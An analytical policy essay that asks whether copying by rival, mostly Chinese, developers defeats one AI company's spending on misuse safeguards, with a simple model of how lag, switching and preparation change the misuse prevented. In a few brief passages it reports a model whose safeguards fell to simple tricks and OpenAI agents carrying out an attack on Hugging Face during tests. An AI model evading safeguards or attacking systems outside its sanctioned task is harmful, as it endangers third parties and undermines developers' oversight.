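Anthropic's concern about careless competitors can be combined with the concern about copying to make a general argument against one developer spending heavily on safeguards:

1. Safeguards cost the developer money and users.
2. After some months, a rival has a model with the same dangerous capability.
3. The rival's model lacks comparable safeguards.
4. People who want to misuse AI switch to it.
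5. The spending therefore buys only a delay, and leaves the careful developer weaker than its competitors.

The claim about cost is less certain than it sounds. Anthropic said in February that it had introduced its main safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at "reasonable costs", though it warned that stronger ones might cost much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission, but he gives no amounts. Some safety work also attracts customers. For example, a bank would pay more for an AI agent that ignores instructions planted in an email.

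There is fairly good evidence that the accused companies' models lag by several months and have weaker safeguards. GLM-5.3, for instance, refused plain harmful requests, but simple tricks got past its safeguards. There is much less evidence about how many misusers would switch to these models. The attacker in the South Korean bank breaches used two Chinese models and an American one, so the choice isn't always between a safeguarded American model and an unsafeguarded Chinese copy.

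Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on the word "only". A delay may be worth a lot, depending on the numbers.

### How much misuse a delay prevents

Suppose a developer's safeguards block a share *e* of the attempts to misuse its model. After *L* months a rival releases an equally capable copy with no safeguards, and a share *d* of misusers switch to it. Over a period of *T* months, the share of misuse that the safeguards prevent is

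$$P = \frac{e\,[L + (T-L)(1-d)]}{T}$$

For the first *L* months, the safeguards apply to everyone. After that, they apply only to the misusers who haven't switched.

With the invented values *e* = 0.9, *T* = 24 and *d* = 0.8, a lag of five months makes the bracket 5 + 19 × 0.2 = 8.8, so the safeguards prevent 0.9 × 8.8 / 24, or 33%, of misuse over the two years. They prevent 54% with a lag of 12 months, and would prevent 90% if no copy ever appeared. Each extra month of lag adds three percentage points.

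In this example, the safeguards are still useful, but a copy that appears after five months removes almost two-thirds of their benefit.

The formula assumes that all misuse is equally harmful and spread evenly over the two years. It also covers only one model, whereas a developer may release a stronger one every few months, each with its own protected period. A developer that always safeguards its newest model therefore protects the most dangerous abilities for about *L* months at a time, however many older models rivals have copied. On the other hand, the formula omits people who would never have tried to misuse the original but may be attracted by a free copy.

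### How much of the loss comes from copying

A common reply is that models without safeguards would exist anyway, because Chinese companies can build strong models themselves. According to the newsletter Interconnected, for example, losing access to American models would set them back only temporarily. If that is right, copying causes only part of the loss. The harm from distillation is what safeguards would have prevented during the extra time these companies would have needed to catch up without copying.

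Nobody has observed how far rivals would lag without copying, because they have been training on American models' answers for years. The most careful estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains the method. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Drawing partly on experiments in which DeepSeek distilled R1, IFP estimated that distillation erases about half of that lead, or 6.5 months.

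Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, gave similar figures at a conference in July. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that he put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation by Chinese companies. A policy paper from Anthropic gives a possible lead of 12 to 24 months, but this estimate assumes action against both distillation and the evasion of chip controls, so it doesn't isolate the effect of copying.

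On IFP's figures, with the other numbers unchanged, safeguards prevent 57% of misuse over two years without copying and about 38% with it, so copying reduces the share prevented by roughly 20 percentage points. If there were no rival, safeguards would prevent 90%. The other 33 points are lost because, even without copying, the rival would catch up after 13 months and release a model without safeguards.

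How much of the loss is due to copying depends heavily on the period. Over one year, copying would account for all of it, because the rival would not yet have caught up on its own. Over five years, copying would account for much less. The argument that such models would exist anyway is therefore a good reason not to expect too much from stopping distillation. It should not reassure a developer that spends on safeguards, because a rival that builds a dangerous model without copying defeats those safeguards just as thoroughly.

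IFP's 13 months is the weakest number in this calculation because it depends on the assumption that Chinese and American developers get similar results from the same computing power. If Chinese engineers get more from each chip, they would have caught up sooner without copying, and distillation would explain less. ChinaTalk rejects this possibility because developers with more computing power can run more experiments and so should find efficiencies at least as fast. ChinaTalk also suspects that the total benefit of following the leader is larger than 6.5 months. Even without distillation, a follower could learn from published research and buy the same training data and practice environments months later at a much lower price.

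### Time for defenders

A delay is more useful if people use it to prepare. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* advises anyone worried about the most powerful American model to expect a Chinese equivalent about six months later. Software companies and hospitals could treat that date as their deadline for preparing. Anthropic took a similar line in its June 2026 proposals for regulation. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposals combined duties for developers with investment in society's ability to withstand biological attacks and cyberattacks.

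Preparation also makes the safeguards more valuable. In the example with a five-month lag, suppose defenders spend those five months fixing their systems, which halves the damage from every later attack. A larger share of the harm that would occur without safeguards then falls within those five months, when the safeguards still apply to everyone. The safeguards therefore prevent 43% of the total harm, up from 33%.

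A short delay before rivals copy a model helps most with software flaws, which defenders can sometimes fix in days once a programme such as Project Glasswing has found them. Defences against a new pathogen, such as vaccines or better ventilation in buildings, usually take far longer than five months, so a short delay mostly just postpones the danger from biological weapons.

A developer's spending on safeguards protects other people only until a rival copies the model without them, unless somebody else spends money on defence in the meantime, which the developer can't make anyone do.

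### What a copy can't undo

The argument that copying defeats safety spending concerns only misuse, but a developer's safety budget also covers other risks. For example, training a model to resist hijacking protects the customers who use it as an agent. A bank that runs Claude keeps this protection no matter how many companies have copied Claude's coding ability.

Developers also spend money to keep their own models under control. The agents that carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, were OpenAI's own, running in OpenAI's tests. Better monitoring inside OpenAI might have stopped them, whether or not a rival had copied OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scaling policy lists sabotage by AI systems, including those used within AI companies, as a separate danger from the misuse of its products.

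This convincingly answers the claim that copying defeats all spending on safety. But the answer doesn't apply to spending on misuse filters, and the spending it does apply to protects the world only from the careful developer's own models. If Amodei is right that a more capable swarm of badly aligned agents could do enormous damage, a rival that copies the capability and skips the monitoring could release such a swarm too.

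### The race to the top

Amodei's main defence of spending on safety even if rivals don't is that other companies copy good practices as well as capabilities. In the November essay he calls this a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that others can adopt them, and competes for staff and customers partly on its safety record. He tells recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

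There is some evidence that American developers copy each other's safety measures. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its 2023 policy, and that some companies later built filters like its own for content about biological weapons. If competitors match the spending, it no longer puts the first developer at a disadvantage.

The mechanism should be weaker for the companies accused of copying Claude. They compete less with Anthropic for recruits, since Chinese researchers increasingly stay in China to work, and many of their customers choose them for price. But Zhipu did delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for safety testing, four months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Whether Zhipu was following Anthropic's example is unknown.

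Developers can also follow each other toward weaker safety practices. Anthropic, which had promised to pause, gave up the promise because it expected others not to pause. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei tends to assert, rather than argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The same objection applies to the Race to the Top, for which Amodei's evidence is mostly his own experience of recruiting.

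### Slowing the followers

If Chinese developers depend on American models, an American developer that slows down also slows them. The dependence that makes copying a threat would therefore also make restraint more effective.

ChinaTalk gives the most detailed version of this argument. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who keeps up with less effort by riding close behind the leader, sheltered from the wind. If American developers held each new model back for six months to test it, Chinese developers would start learning from it six months later, and the real gap might stay the same or even grow. Restricting American developers' computing power would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes several times more computing power, so losing a large share of that power would set progress back less than one might expect. *America First*, a newsletter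 essay, reaches a similar but admittedly speculative conclusion about open-weight models outside the United States.

Delaying a model's release can slow a rival that copies it, but only up to a point, as IFP's figures illustrate. Suppose a rival can match a new model 6.5 months after its release by copying it, or in 13 months independently. If the developer releases the model as soon as it is ready, the rival has the capability after 6.5 months. If the developer holds it for six months first, the rival has it after 12.5 months. Holding it longer adds at most another half month, because the rival would match it independently by month 13.

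The reply also assumes that no other company sells a similar model in the meantime. OpenAI, for example, was selling GPT-5.5 while Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. If one developer withholds its model, copiers may just use a competitor's. Customers would switch too, and the careful developer would lose revenue without slowing anyone in China.

So the reply is convincing for a group of leading developers acting together, but not for one acting alone. Even a group may not gain enough time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He also favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

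### Who gains from the alarm

Anthropic is the main accuser and the source of most of the numbers, and it would profit if its rivals fell behind. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for slower development. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the resulting rules would fall hardest on new companies. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times described the plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

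The complaint extends beyond Anthropic. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to win support for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Those goals conflict, which suggests that the companies find the idea useful whatever policy they want.

An accuser's motive is a good reason to discount evidence that only the accuser can check. Chhabra's estimate of 12 to 18 months deserves little weight by itself because Anthropic hasn't published the reasoning behind it. IFP's similar estimate deserves more because others can examine its assumptions. But a motive doesn't prove the argument wrong, and the people who dismiss the danger have motives too. In July about 200 American startups signed a letter asking the Trump administration not to ban Chinese open-weight models,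 which many startups use because they are cheap.

Sanctions on distillation would hurt Anthropic's competitors and not Anthropic, but a six-week delay in training sets back Anthropic itself, and outside evaluators with access to its offices could embarrass it. A reader can reasonably take Anthropic's concern about dangerous models more seriously because of the delay, and still want independent evidence that copying is as damaging as Anthropic claims.

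### Chips, withholding and agreements

Each proposed policy would change a different number in the calculation. The table starts from the example with a five-month lag and changes one number at a time.

| Change | Misuse prevented over two years | What might bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | – |
| The copy appears after 12 months | 54% | Chip controls or less copying |
| The developer holds its model back for six months before release | 54% | Withholding, if no competitor sells an equivalent |
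| Only half of misusers switch to the copy | 54% | A copy that is harder to get or to run |
| The copy itself blocks 30% of misuse | 52% | An agreement that includes the rival |

Export controls on chips keep the rival further behind whether or not it copies. Anthropic argued in February that large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips, so the controls limit both copying and independent development. They are more robust than a ban on copying because they don't depend on catching each false account. But they do nothing to make the rival's model safer, and they may make cooperation harder. In a mathematical model of an AI race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, the leader may pause while the follower sprints to overtake it. The follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it runs short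 of chips. A simple two-player model isn't enough to decide policy, but it is a reason to share evidence of dangerous incidents with Chinese developers even while restricting their chips.

Withholding a model prevents almost all misuse by outsiders for as long as the developer withholds it, but it also deprives honest customers of the model and the developer of income from it. Uren thinks the US export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June probably would have stopped Chinese copying, but the government lifted them by the end of the month. A developer can also withhold a model selectively and give defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Selective withholding seems most worthwhile when a model has a dangerous capability far beyond that of any model competitors sell.

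An agreement among American developers would make withholding work better, because copiers and customers could not move to another company. It would also spread the cost of safeguards. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei wants the government to exempt such an agreement from antitrust law. But an agreement limited to American companies would leave Chinese models without safeguards once they caught up. Mowshowitz makes the related point in *AI #179 Part 2* that a law can't both let anyone publish any open-weight model and deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks.

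An agreement that included Chinese developers could make the copied models safer as well as delay them. In the example, a copy that blocked 30% of misuse would help about as much as six more months of lag. A requirement to block misuse would also be easier to check than a limit on the pace of research. Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, and a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering questions, but anyone can test a model after its release. The requirement would have to cover open weights too.

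Chinese companies would probably accept such terms only in return for relief from sanctions. If they did, a commitment in Anthropic's current scaling policy would apply. If every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that its risks are contained, Anthropic must match their level of safety and delay its own models until it does. That would restore part of the promise Anthropic withdrew in February, provided its rivals keep it too.
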